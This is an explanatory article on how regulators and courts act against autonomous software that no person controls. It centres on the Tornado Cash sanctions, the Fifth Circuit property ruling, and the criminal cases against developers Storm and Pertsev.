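# Enforcement actions against autonomous software entities that no person fully controls

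## How software can run without anyone in control, and what a regulator can act against

Regulators, prosecutors and courts have tried to apply the law to computer programs that run without a single person in charge. Most of the cases so far concern programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a mixer, which is a program that pools users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders can hardly link deposits to withdrawals. In the same year the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO, a loose group of token holders behind a trading program. A smaller and newer set of incidents involves AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. In each case an authority had to find someone or something to act against, and the difficulty of doing so depends on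 how the software works and who can still change it.

### A lending program and its parts

Suppose a small company writes a program, Lantern, that makes loans. Savers deposit digital dollars and earn interest. A borrower deposits 150 dollars' worth of ether, a cryptocurrency, and borrows 100 digital dollars. If the ether's value falls below 120 dollars, Lantern sells it and pays the savers back. No employee reads an application or approves the sale.

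Lantern runs on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many independent computers keep in identical copies. New transactions join the record in batches called blocks. Each block contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it, so nobody can rewrite an old entry unnoticed. Operators called validators check transactions and add them to the chain. On Ethereum, the blockchain that Tornado Cash and Ooki DAO used, a validator must first put up a large sum of ether as collateral, as Judge Don Willett (2024) explained in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, an appeals ruling on the Tornado Cash sanctions. It matters for enforcement that a single operator can hardly keep a transaction off an open blockchain of this kind or undo one, according to background notes by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026).

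People use Lantern through a wallet, which is software or a device that stores their private keys and signs their transactions. Each account has a public address, like an account number, and a private key, like a password. Anyone can look up an address's full transaction history, but usually only the owner knows whose address it is until somebody matches it to a name.

Lantern itself is a smart contract, or in practice several of them. A smart contract is a program that sits on a blockchain and runs automatically when a user calls it. It has its own address and can hold money there. It need not be a contract in the legal sense. A call to Lantern is a transaction like any other, so validators have to add it to the chain, but nobody has to approve what Lantern does with a deposit. Willett's statement that smart contracts do not require validators is therefore imprecise.

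Most of Lantern's customers never see any of this. They use its front end, an ordinary website or app that shows balances and turns clicks into transactions. The company rents a server for it. A user with some technical skill can skip the front end and call the smart contract directly.

### Four degrees of control

A developer who puts a smart contract on Ethereum gets no special power over it by default. *Decentralization Paradox* (2022), a study of Ethereum tokens, notes that the developer has to write any owner or administrator role into the code. Control over Lantern therefore depends on its design, which can change during the program's life. Projects in decentralised finance ("DeFi", financial services that run on smart contracts) typically begin under one person or a small council and move towards wider control, according to *Concentration in Governance Control Across Decentralised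 Finance Protocols* (2025). Lantern can pass through four degrees of control on the way.

**The company holds the keys.** Administrator keys are credentials that let their holder change or pause a smart contract or move the funds in it. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (Northern District of California, 2023), Judge William Orrick accepted the CFTC's account that such keys had allowed the company behind the trading program to update the code, suspend trading and direct users' funds.

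Some programs can be changed even though they are stored on a record that nobody can rewrite. The lawyers Daniel Davis and Alexander Kim, in Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025), compare the usual method to an office. Users always go to the same front desk, which is one smart contract, and it passes their requests to a back office, which is another. The code of each contract never changes, but whoever holds the keys can open a new back office and point the front desk to it. Lawyers and judges call a smart contract set up this way mutable, and one that nobody can change or remove immutable.

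*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined the 500 smart contracts with the largest ether balances and estimated that those under an administrator key held about 2.5 million ether. That figure is probably too high, because the method relies on log entries that can also appear when an owner gives up the role. The paper also counted roughly 200 billion dollars in stablecoins and other tokenised assets that depend on such keys.

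**Token holders vote on the use of the keys.** The company now issues governance tokens, which are tradable crypto assets that let holders vote on Lantern's interest rates, upgrades and spending. The holders form a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that governs software or funds through votes recorded on a blockchain. Holders with more tokens usually get more votes, and anyone can buy tokens without giving a name.

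DAOs vary a good deal in how much a vote achieves. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines the code and documentation of 48 DAOs with large treasuries. In 24 of them, holders vote on the blockchain itself, and anyone can trigger the smart contract that carries out a proposal once it has passed. In the other 24, holders vote on an outside platform, which is free, but someone then has to carry out the result. This is usually a handful of well-known members who share control of a wallet, and they can decline. Even among the DAOs that vote on the blockchain, 11 give a designated wallet the power to veto a proposal. A few people can therefore often block what the holders decide. The sample may understate how common this is, because it excludes DAOs that confine decisions to a closed group.

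The handover can also be a formality. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, advises supervisors to check whether the founders kept most of the tokens, still write most of the proposals or still collect most of the fees (*Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance*, 2026). If Lantern's founders hold 60 per cent of the votes, the handover to the DAO has changed little beyond the paperwork.

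**The keys are gone for only some contracts.** Lantern's DAO might next permanently give up all its powers over the vault, the smart contract that holds the deposits, and keep its powers over the rest. The vault would then be immutable, but the members could still run the front end and choose the oracle, the outside service that supplies Lantern with the price of ether. Whoever chooses the oracle can trigger the sale of every borrower's collateral without touching the vault, so the FATF counts control over oracles as a sign that someone is in charge. Tornado Cash was in a similar position when the Treasury sanctioned it, with immutable pools and a DAO that could vote only on optional features around them.

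**Nobody can change anything.** Finally, Lantern could use a fixed formula for interest, take its prices from trading on another immutable program, and leave the token holders nothing to vote on. *Decentralization Paradox* calls smart contracts like this "effectively ungoverned", and also applies the term to those whose owner has a title but no real power. Willett noted that once a smart contract has become immutable, no one can reclaim control over it. He compared it with a vending machine, whose owner can restock it, move it or unplug it. Lantern would have no one in that position, so nobody could fix a programming error or exclude a customer whom its developers would rather not serve.

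A regulator may not be able to tell which of these descriptions fits Lantern, because the code is often public but the identities of the people behind the wallets are not. The FATF therefore sorts DeFi arrangements partly by whether an authority can find the controllers. Some have identifiable controllers, some have controllers who hide behind pseudonyms, and some have none. The FATF's standards apply only to persons with "control or sufficient influence" over the software, not to the software itself. The FATF recommends the same fallback measures for programs whose controllers supervisors cannot identify as for programs with no controller.

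Few authorities have made much progress with the search. Of 142 jurisdictions that reported to the FATF, 132 had not identified any arrangement on their territory to which the standards apply, and only two had licensed or registered one. The FATF finds that central control often persists behind claims of decentralisation, so these figures do not show that most such programs are ownerless. It attributes the poor results to cross-border operation, scarce technical expertise and unclear lines of control.

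### What the state can do, and what each tool requires

A government uses a **sanctions listing** to forbid dealings with a person and block that person's property. In the United States, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the Treasury that administers sanctions, adds names to the list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDN list), mainly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). OFAC does not have to sue or catch anybody first, because the prohibition applies to everyone who might deal with the listed person, including banks, exchanges and ordinary users. But IEEPA covers property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and Willett read "property" in its everyday sense of something a person can own. A foreign company that holds Lantern's keys fits easily within these rules, because it is a person and the contracts it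 controls look much like its property.

A **civil suit** can end in a fine and an injunction (a court order to stop), but it needs a defendant whom the law recognises as a person. The Commodity Exchange Act, on which the CFTC relies, defines "person" to include individuals, associations, partnerships, corporations and trusts. In the Ooki DAO case, the court treated a DAO as an unincorporated association, a group that acts for a common purpose without a registered legal form. The court also needs jurisdiction, which in that case required enough contact between the defendant and the United States, and the defendant must receive notice of the suit.

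Notice matters even if the defendant never appears in court. The court can then enter a default judgment, taking the plaintiff's well-pleaded facts as true, but it may not grant more than the complaint demanded, so that the defendant knows beforehand what it risks by not responding. Even after judgment, a fine has little effect unless there is money the court can reach, and an injunction has little effect unless somebody can stop the conduct. When the Northern District of California ordered the removal of Ooki DAO's website, it observed that this might be the only way to give its injunction any effect.

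A **criminal charge** requires a person or company to accuse and, for most serious offences, proof of what the accused knew or intended. To imprison someone, the state must also get hold of them. The FATF describes the case against Samourai Wallet, a mixing service whose two founders had advertised it to criminals. Icelandic authorities obtained data from the service's server, and Portugal extradited one of the founders. In November 2025 the two were sentenced to five and four years in prison, and they have forfeited more than 6 million dollars in fees.

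**Freezing** stops an asset from moving, and **forfeiture** transfers it to the state. Both require property and, on a blockchain, someone with the technical power to control it. Lantern's digital dollars are a stablecoin, a token that its issuer keeps at the value of an ordinary currency. Many issuers can freeze tokens at any address, including the address of an immutable smart contract. According to the FATF, stablecoins make up 90 per cent of the crypto assets in DeFi, which gives issuers unusually broad power to freeze assets there. The ether in Lantern has no issuer, so an authority would have to wait until it reached an exchange that holds customers' funds, or find someone with administrator keys who could pause the program.

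Last, an authority can give an **order to an intermediary**, a person or company whose service the software or its users need. NIST points out that blockchain systems still depend on web servers and commercial cloud platforms. Lantern's web host, for example, could take the front end down within the hour. Such an order can work even if nobody knows who wrote Lantern, as long as the intermediary is within the authority's reach and able to obey. But it doesn't stop the program itself, so although most customers would lose access, those who can call the smart contract directly would carry on as before.

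These tools rely on a legal person, property, a defendant who can receive notice and someone able to obey an order, and code without a controller may lack all four. Once Lantern's last keys are gone, for example, there may be no legal person behind the program, because the company has dissolved and the tokens confer no powers. On Willett's reading, the code is not property, since nobody can own it or shut others out of it. The deposits are property, but they belong to the savers and borrowers. A plaintiff has no one to serve with papers, and a judge has no one who could carry out an order to stop. The people around the program remain, including its former developers, its users, the operators of any front end and the issuer of its stablecoin. For programs that really have no controller, the FATF points supervisors towards regulated businesses in that group.

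AI agents can also operate without a person directing each step, but their actions can be harder to predict than a smart contract's. Lantern does nothing until a user calls it, and under identical conditions the same call always gives the same result, a property that *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026) lists among the defining features of smart contracts. Anyone who can read Lantern's code can therefore work out in advance the price at which it will sell a borrower's ether. An AI agent is given a goal and chooses how to pursue it with whatever tools, accounts or money it has, so the person who set the goal may not know in advance what the agent will do.

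## The sanctions on Tornado Cash and the court ruling that undid them

In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, although the developers had given up control of its central smart contracts two years earlier. A district court in Texas upheld the listing in 2023. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2024, holding that code nobody can own is not property. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list in March 2025. Much of the dispute was about which parts of the mixer somebody still controlled.

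### The pools, the relayers and the DAO

Tornado Cash hides the link on Ethereum's public record between the address that deposits money and the address that withdraws it. Developers including Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev put its first smart contracts on Ethereum in 2019.

The central smart contracts are called pools, and each pool handles deposits of one size in one kind of crypto asset. A user who wants to move 100 ether sends it to the 100-ether pool and receives a secret key. Later the user presents the key, and the pool pays 100 ether to a different address. If only one user has money in the pool, anybody can work out where it went. Matching a withdrawal to a deposit is harder with five users and very hard with thousands. Willett used a series of diagrams to explain that every deposit helps to hide all the others, whatever the depositor's motives.

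A withdrawal incurs a fee in ether, which a newly created address does not have, and funding it from an old address would restore the link that the user wanted to break. Third parties called relayers solve this problem by paying the fee and deducting it, along with their own charge, from the sum withdrawn. They never hold the user's ether. Relayers are optional, but about 84 per cent of transactions used one, according to government records that the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas cited in *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury* (2023). Anyone can become a relayer by locking up some TORN, the mixer's governance token. A separate smart contract, the relayer registry, collects a fee on most relayed transactions and pays it to TORN holders who have locked up their tokens to vote.

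At first the developers could update the pools. In 2020 they announced a "trusted setup ceremony" in which they would give up that power. More than 1,100 people took part, and at least twenty smart contracts, including the pools, became immutable. The developers then announced the DAO and issued TORN, a token whose holders could vote on new projects and optional features but not on the pools. Most holders never registered their tokens to vote.

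The government gave the DAO a larger role. It said the developers wrote new smart contracts, the DAO approved and deployed them, and older versions then fell out of use. It quoted Semenov, who had described the DAO as responsible for all deployments and important decisions. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the DAO could launch a new pool and encourage people to use it, but anyone could keep using an old immutable one.

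### Two designations in three months

On 8 August 2022 OFAC listed the mixer's website, 37 of its smart contracts and an address that accepted donations. At least twenty of the 37 were immutable. OFAC relied on an executive order that allows it to block the property of anyone who materially supports serious cyberattacks from abroad. Its main example of such an attacker was the Lazarus Group, an already sanctioned hacking group run by the North Korean state.

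The Treasury alleged that Tornado Cash had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by Lazarus, according to a summary by Levin, McDonald and colleagues at Sullivan & Cromwell, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*. The $7 billion figure is hard to accept as an estimate of criminal money. Willett cited a finding that nearly a quarter of the funds sent to mixers in 2022 had ties to money laundering. If that share held for Tornado Cash, less than $2 billion of the $7 billion would be criminal. The evidence on Lazarus was more specific, because OFAC had traced some of the stolen ether into the mixer on the public record.

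On 8 November 2022 OFAC replaced this designation with one that covered 53 Ethereum addresses. The new designation added a second legal basis, an executive order against supporting the North Korean government. Lazarus had stolen more than 600 million dollars in one theft and 100 million in another, and OFAC found that Tornado Cash had helped launder the proceeds of both. OFAC did not claim that North Korea owned or controlled the mixer.

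OFAC's new designation also described the sanctioned entity, "Tornado Cash", as an organisation made up of its founders, other developers and the DAO. OFAC did not list any of these people individually.

Americans could no longer use the mixer, and those with ether in a pool needed a licence from OFAC to take it out. They could still read, copy and teach the code. Some users had ordinary reasons for wanting privacy. Tyler Almeida had donated to the Ukrainian war effort through Tornado Cash because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. Kevin Vitale started using it after somebody linked his crypto activity to his physical address. They and four other users sued the Treasury in September 2022.

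### How the Treasury won in Texas and Florida

The listing was lawful only if there was a foreign national or other person whom OFAC could list, the smart contracts were property, and that person had an interest in them. The users disputed all three points, but on 17 August 2023 Judge Robert Pitman of the Texas district court ruled for the government on each.

Pitman applied a standard that favoured OFAC. Under the precedents of the time, courts accepted an agency's reading of its own regulations in matters of national security unless it was "plainly inconsistent" with them. He therefore did not have to decide whether OFAC's reading was the best one.

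OFAC's regulations define a person to include an association. Pitman took "association" in its ordinary sense, a body of people who have combined for a common purpose. He found that the founders, developers and DAO met this definition because they had advertised jobs, kept a fund to pay contributors and set up a system for paying relayers. The users objected that many people held TORN without meaning to take part in anything. Pitman agreed with the government that these holders were much like shareholders who never vote, whose inaction does not stop a company from being a company.

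Pitman found that the smart contracts were property, relying on a long list in the regulations that includes "contracts of any nature whatsoever". He considered a smart contract a kind of unilateral contract, an offer that anybody can accept by meeting its terms. The users had compared the pools to a vending machine, and Pitman replied that a vending machine is also an offer of this kind. He did not think it mattered that nobody could change the code.

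Pitman found that the DAO had an interest in the relayer fees, which gave it a regular income in TORN. OFAC's regulations cover an interest "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". He compared the DAO with Hamas, which a court in an earlier case had found to have an interest in the assets of a charity that raised money for it. The users warned that if OFAC could list ownerless code, it could forbid other abstract things too. Pitman called this argument circular because it assumed that the code was ownerless, and he thought the evidence suggested that it had an owner.

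The users also argued that the sanctions violated their freedom of speech. Pitman held that people have a right to donate to causes but no right to do so through a particular service. The users did not appeal on this point.

Another challenge failed in Florida two months later, in October 2023, when Judge T. Kent Wetherell upheld the designation in *Coin Center v. Yellen*. Coin Center, a group that campaigns on cryptocurrency policy, had brought the case with several other plaintiffs. In extracts published by The Volokh Conspiracy (*Government Blocking of "Tornado Cash" Cryptocurrency-Related Service Was Legal*), Wetherell rejects the claim that the sanctions violated freedom of association, because they did not force any group to name its donors and people could still give anonymously by other means. One plaintiff had described Tornado Cash as part of a "regular rotation of privacy tools".

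The Florida ruling gave the Treasury a second win, but it is weak evidence that the later appeals decision was wrong. A district court's ruling does not bind other courts, and both district judges ruled before the Supreme Court changed the rules on deference to agencies.

### The reversal on property

In June 2024, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* ended the courts' forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute as long as it was reasonable. The Court told judges to find the best reading themselves. The appeals court therefore had to decide whether OFAC's view was right, while Pitman had asked whether it was tenable.

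On 26 November 2024, a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals, which covers Texas, reversed the district court's decision. Judge Willett's opinion addressed only whether the immutable smart contracts were property. If they were not, OFAC could not block them, regardless of whether Tornado Cash was a person or had an interest in them.

IEEPA does not define property. Willett found that dictionaries from around 1977, when Congress passed the act, all tie the word to ownership, as did the Treasury's own brief. An owner must have some power over a thing, though not complete power, and the Supreme Court treats the right to exclude other people as one of the most essential parts of ownership. After the 2020 ceremony, nobody had any such power over the pools. They kept running despite the sanctions, and even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money.

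The Treasury also pointed to OFAC's own definition, which refers to contracts and services "of any nature". Willett answered that everything else on the list, from bank deposits to ships, is something people can own, so the general terms should cover only things of that sort. He added that the pools were neither contracts nor services.

A contract needs at least two parties. A mixer's operator can offer to mix deposits, and a customer can accept by sending ether. An immutable pool has no operator, so a user who sends ether to it has nobody to make an agreement with. Willett reasoned that even if the developers had once made an offer to the public, they withdrew it when they gave up control. He rejected the comparison with a vending machine because its owner keeps control and can unplug it.

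The pools are not a service in the sense the Treasury had in mind, because they involve no human effort. Willett called them tools that people use to perform a service. He also pointed out that having a right to a service is different from owning whatever provides it. For example, a homeowner may own a right to rubbish collection without owning the rubbish collector.

Finally, the Treasury compared the pools to patents and copyrights, which are intangible but still count as property. It argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools in a similar way. Willett replied that profit is relevant to whether someone has an interest in property, but that the Treasury first had to show that the pools were property. He also disagreed with Pitman about the facts. The fees came from the relayer registry, which was mutable, and went to TORN holders who had locked up their tokens. He saw no evidence that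 any of those holders were foreign or that the organisation itself received anything.

*Loper Bright* probably mattered more than Willett's opinion suggests. He wrote that the Treasury would lose even under OFAC's own definition, but he interpreted that definition for himself. Under the old standard, he would have asked only whether OFAC's interpretation was plainly wrong. *Loper Bright* also has an exception for cases in which Congress has expressly given an agency the power to define a term, and IEEPA authorises regulations "prescribing definitions". Willett mentioned the exception without deciding whether it applied. Another court might use the exception to give OFAC more room, but the court would still have to explain how "property" can include something that nobody can own.

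Courts rarely rule that OFAC has exceeded its authority, according to the law firm Sidley in *Fifth Circuit Issues Rare Finding* (2024). Sidley also described this ruling as among the first to review OFAC's reading of the statutes since *Loper Bright*.

The judges did not decide whether an organisation made up of developers and a DAO is a person that OFAC can list, or whether that organisation had an interest in the pools. They also did not rule on mutable smart contracts. Willett remarked that developers can disconnect mutable contracts and in that sense own them, and Levin and colleagues concluded that OFAC may still be able to sanction such contracts. The decision did not overturn the designation of Tornado Cash itself, as the law blog Fintech and Digital Assets noted in *Fifth Circuit Overturns OFAC Sanctions Against Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2024). The Treasury could therefore have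 argued for keeping the organisation, its website and the relayer registry on the list.

### Does ownership require control?

The Treasury's argument about revenue from the pools was reasonable. Most users wanted a relayer, the registry charged the relayers, and the relayers would have had no business without the pools. In the district court, the users compared the DAO to a power company that earns more in hot weather but does not own the weather. Pitman answered that a power company does own its equipment. The pools were like the equipment because the developers had built them, and like the weather because the developers could no longer turn them off. Still, Willett was right that earning money from a thing does not make it property. The Treasury's argument is stronger for the registry, which could be changed and collected the fees.

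Willett's step from control to ownership is easier to question, because people often still own things they have lost control of. A space agency owns a probe that has stopped answering commands, and a shipping company can own a wreck it can't reach. These owners keep a legal right, so the agency could sue somebody who recovered the probe and sold it. Willett showed that nobody had the technical means to exclude people from the pools, and inferred that nobody had the right to.

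The gap barely weakens his conclusion here, because the developers had publicly given up their powers and nobody claimed to own the pools. The ruling would be harder to apply to a developer who destroyed the keys but still claimed a legal right in the running program. The Treasury's comparison with copyright came close to this question, but OFAC had not used it to justify the designation, and Willett held that it was too late to raise it in court.

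The property-law blog Inverse Condemnation compared the passage on dominion to *Pierson v. Post*, an 1805 New York case in which a man killed and took a fox that a hunter was chasing. The court held that the chase alone had not made the fox the hunter's property. The comparison supports Willett's reasoning. A wild fox or a chair left on the pavement has no owner but can become the property of whoever takes it, while nobody can take ownership of an abandoned pool. The pools are therefore unusual even among things without owners.

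The common law generally makes it hard to leave a thing without an owner, partly because it relies on owners to take responsibility for what they have. The Tornado Cash developers left their software without one by making an irreversible change to the code. J.P. Koning, who writes about money and payments, objects in *Tornado Cash un-OFAC'ed* (Moneyness, 2024) that the ruling protects dangerous software precisely because nobody controls it. The ruling could also give developers who fear sanctions a reason to destroy their keys, but they could then no longer repair mistakes, and the ruling protects only the code. Willett accepted that his reading had real drawbacks and said that amending IEEPA was up to Congress.

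Koning suggests that OFAC could target users instead. He argues that each depositor provides North Korea with a service, even unintentionally, because every deposit makes the pool better at hiding North Korean money. OFAC could fine Americans for this, perhaps $10,000 each, and threaten foreign users and relayers with sanctions. This plan does not require the code to be property. It would work by deterring people, though the pools themselves would keep running.

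It is hard to treat a deposit as a service to North Korea. A person who puts 100 ether into a pool has no dealings with Lazarus and cannot keep Lazarus from using the same pool. It would be easier to justify fining a relayer, who runs a business and handles particular withdrawals, or someone who continued after a specific warning from OFAC. Willett had a related worry that, under the original sanctions, people might break the law merely by receiving money from the mixer, because anyone can send crypto assets to an address without its owner's consent.

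If Willett is right, his reasoning applies well beyond mixers. Steven Levy, a Manhattan prosecutor who wrote about the case for the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog *Notice & Comment*, argues that the government can no longer ban Bitcoin under IEEPA. Criminals use Bitcoin, but no one controls the network or can exclude people from it. If OFAC tried to ban it, Levy expects that Bitcoin's supporters would sue in a district court within the Fifth Circuit and almost certainly win. He seems right about the network as a whole, but OFAC could still block a sanctioned person's bitcoins, because individual coins have owners who can spend them and keep others from doing so.

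The same distinction applies to Tornado Cash. The ether in a pool belongs to the people who deposited it, and Lazarus was under sanctions before the mixer was. OFAC could still forbid Americans to deal in Lazarus's ether, wherever it was. But it lost the ability to put a whole pool off limits without showing whose money was involved in a given transaction. That was a serious loss, because mixers are designed to make that hard to show.

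### The delisting and the end of the lawsuits

The appeals court sent the case back to Pitman with instructions to rule for the users. On 21 March 2025, before he had entered a final judgment, the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list. This went further than the appeals court had required, because it covered the whole organisation and not only the immutable smart contracts. The Treasury presented the delisting as an exercise of its discretion and did not concede that the sanctions had been unlawful.

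The U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2025), filed the same day, described the case as "now moot", meaning that there was nothing left to decide. This mattered to the users because, if Pitman had dismissed the case as moot, no order would have prevented OFAC from listing the pools again. Because of that risk, US courts usually require a defendant who voluntarily stops doing something to show that it will not start again.

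Pitman entered final judgment for the users in April 2025 and permanently barred OFAC from enforcing the designation, even though OFAC had already lifted the sanctions.

The Florida case ended differently, without a ruling from the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit on whether immutable code is property. Coin Center had appealed, and lawyers had seen a chance that the Eleventh Circuit would disagree with the Fifth, which would have made a Supreme Court ruling more likely. But the Treasury and Coin Center jointly asked the court to end the case. In the motion the government again argued that the delisting "moots" the appeal, as The Block reported in *US Appeals Court allows battle over Tornado Cash sanctions to come to an end* (2025). On 3 July 2025 the court vacated Wetherell's decision and told him to dismiss the suit, according to CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions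 ruling, orders Florida case dismissal*.

The law firm Bracewell (2024) expected some members of Congress to try to extend OFAC's powers to immutable smart contracts. Adding "smart contracts" to a list of examples would not be enough, because Willett's objection was that nobody can own immutable ones. Congress could instead allow OFAC to prohibit transactions with a particular address, whether or not anyone owns the contract there. It would then have to decide how to treat people who receive money from that address without asking for it.

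Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) found in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* that use of the mixer fell sharply under the sanctions and recovered only partly after they ended. The delisting did not resolve the criminal charges against the developers Storm and Semenov. Those charges concerned their own conduct, and prosecutors did not have to show that the pools were anybody's property.

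## The criminal cases against Tornado Cash's developers

When the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list in March 2025, a Dutch court had already sentenced one of its three founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison. Another founder, Roman Storm, was awaiting trial in New York. That August, a jury convicted him on one of three counts and could not agree on the other two. Both men said they were not responsible for transfers they had no power to stop. The Dutch court rejected this defence outright, and the New York jury did not accept it on the count on which it convicted Storm, but neither case is over.

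### The case against Storm

US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against Storm and the third founder, Roman Semenov, on 23 August 2023. Agents arrested Storm the same day, according to the law firm Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025). The indictment charged three conspiracies: to launder money, to violate sanctions under IEEPA, and to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, so prosecutors did not have to show that Storm had moved any stolen ether himself. An agreement with his co-founders could be enough if they had the knowledge and purpose each offence requires.

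Prosecutors described Tornado Cash as a business. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* says the founders created its core features, paid for its infrastructure, promoted it and cashed out more than $12 million in profits. It also says Storm knew of many thefts whose proceeds went through the mixer, worth more than $1 billion in total. The best-known was the theft from Ronin, the network behind the game *Axie Infinity*. Storm kept the business going even after the FBI publicly blamed the Lazarus Group for that theft. According to the law firm Steptoe's *DOJ Trims Charges in Tornado Cash Case* (2025), prosecutors also relied on the front end, which the founders kept running after the pools were in place.

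Storm's lawyers described Tornado Cash as open-source software. They said users controlled their money through their own wallets and private keys, so the founders never held it. They also said that nobody could change the pools or stop a withdrawal, and that Storm never made any agreement with the thieves. This summary comes from *U.S. v. Storm* (2026) by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that sides with Storm.

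The founders could not block a withdrawal from a pool, but they could have taken down the website that most customers used to reach it. Prosecutors and the defense mainly disagreed about which of these facts mattered legally.

### An "unlicensed" business that needed no licence

The money-transmitting charge changed considerably before it reached the jury. Section 1960 of the US criminal code covers three kinds of "unlicensed" business. The first lacks a licence that a state requires. The second has not registered with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces anti-money-laundering rules. The third moves money that the defendant knows came from a crime, or that someone intends to use for one.

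Prosecutors originally accused Storm of failing to register and of moving criminal money. They dropped the registration allegation in May 2025. By then it was public that FinCEN had told the Justice Department that a similar service was unlikely to count as a money transmitter under FinCEN's usual test. That test depends on who controls the money, and the service, like Tornado Cash, never held customers' funds.

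The jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed business, although prosecutors no longer claimed that he should have registered it. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) advises developers of mixers to find out whether they need a licence. The advice is sensible, but a licence would not have answered the charge Storm faced at trial, which was about what he knew.

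A remaining question was whether people can "transmit" money they never hold. Judge Katherine Polk Failla had refused to dismiss the case in September 2024, and did not accept that the offence requires control over the funds. She gave her reasons in a telephone conference and said she did not plan to write them up, so they may have little force outside this case.

Coin Center's *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss* makes the most careful argument against Failla's reasoning, though Coin Center had filed a brief in support of Storm. The registration duty rests on the Bank Secrecy Act, which imposes no obligations by itself but lets the Treasury decide by regulation which businesses must register. Coin Center argues that Failla should therefore have looked to the regulations, that these are ambiguous, and that courts must resolve ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's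 favour.

That is a good argument against the registration charge. But Coin Center accepted that the charge of knowingly moving criminal money did not depend on the regulations and might survive. Prosecutors later dropped the registration charge and won a conviction on the other one. Storm is left with the narrower argument that "transmission" in section 1960 itself does not cover somebody who only supplies software. Steptoe considers this question unsettled.

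### The verdict and the retrial

After a four-week trial, the jury returned its verdict on 6 August 2025. It deadlocked on the more serious charges, money laundering and sanctions violations. The Justice Department's announcement of the conviction omits the deadlock.

Jurors do not give reasons, and a deadlock is not an acquittal, but the different requirements of the counts may explain why the jury divided this way. To convict on the money-transmitting count, jurors had to find that the founders agreed to run a business that moved money they knew to be criminal. For the laundering and sanctions counts, knowing that the money was criminal was not enough. Some jurors may have believed that Storm knew who was using the mixer and kept it going for the profits, but doubted that he meant to help them hide money or evade sanctions.

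Failla said that the "stability of the verdict is very much in play" and that the money-transmitting count raised perhaps the most interesting legal issues. On 30 September 2025 Storm's lawyers asked her to acquit him despite the verdict. They argue that prosecutors proved at most that he failed to prevent crimes, not that he agreed to assist them. Prosecutors opposed the request in November, and the defence filed a reply in December that ended by discussing the First Amendment, as Inner City Press (2026) reported. The two sides have also argued over *Cox v. Sony*, a Supreme Court case about whether an internet provider is liable when its subscribers infringe copyright.

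The standard for such a motion favours the prosecution, because Failla must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the government and ask whether any reasonable jury could have convicted. Storm has a better chance on the legal question of whether section 1960 requires control over the money, because if it does, evidence of what he knew cannot make up for a lack of control.

In March 2026 prosecutors told Failla that they would retry Storm on the two deadlocked counts, and asked for a date in early October. The defence said it was too early to set one before she had ruled on the acquittal motion. A judge can acquit even on counts that a jury failed to decide, so her ruling could make a retrial unnecessary. The motion is still pending, and the retrial has moved from October 2026 to 26 April 2027. Storm's existing conviction carries up to five years in prison, and Failla could wait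 until after the retrial to sentence him.

Prosecutors have cited a new ruling from another mixer case. Roman Sterlingov ran Bitcoin Fog, which laundered about $400 million from 2011 onwards, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bitcoin Fog Operator Convicted of Money Laundering Conspiracy*. In September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld his conviction. The court's two main findings, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, were that prosecutors had connected Sterlingov's conduct closely enough to Washington to hold the trial there, and that their forensic evidence linking him to the mixer was reliable enough. The first finding may help prosecutors defend holding the Tornado Cash trial in New York, even though people could use the service from anywhere. Neither finding helps much with the main dispute, which is whether someone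 can transmit money without holding it. That question did not arise for Bitcoin Fog, because it took in its customers' bitcoin and paid them out of its own holdings.

### The Dutch conviction of Pertsev

The Dutch case was decided first, and its judges had much less difficulty with the autonomy of the code. In May 2024 the district court of Oost-Brabant sentenced Pertsev to five years and four months for money laundering, the term prosecutors had asked for. It also confiscated a Porsche and about 1.9 million euros' worth of cryptocurrency that the authorities had seized from him. The judges found that thieves had laundered ether worth $1.2 billion from 36 hacks, or $2.2 billion by a less restrictive way of counting.

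Pertsev argued that he had meant to provide privacy, so it was up to users not to abuse the mixer, and that its technical design made it impossible for him to prevent abuse. According to de Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), the Dutch judiciary's English summary, the court found that Tornado Cash did what its founders had built it to do, so they were responsible for how it worked. The court reasoned that if Pertsev had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built in a way to do so, and that his lack of control could not excuse him because it resulted from his own decision.

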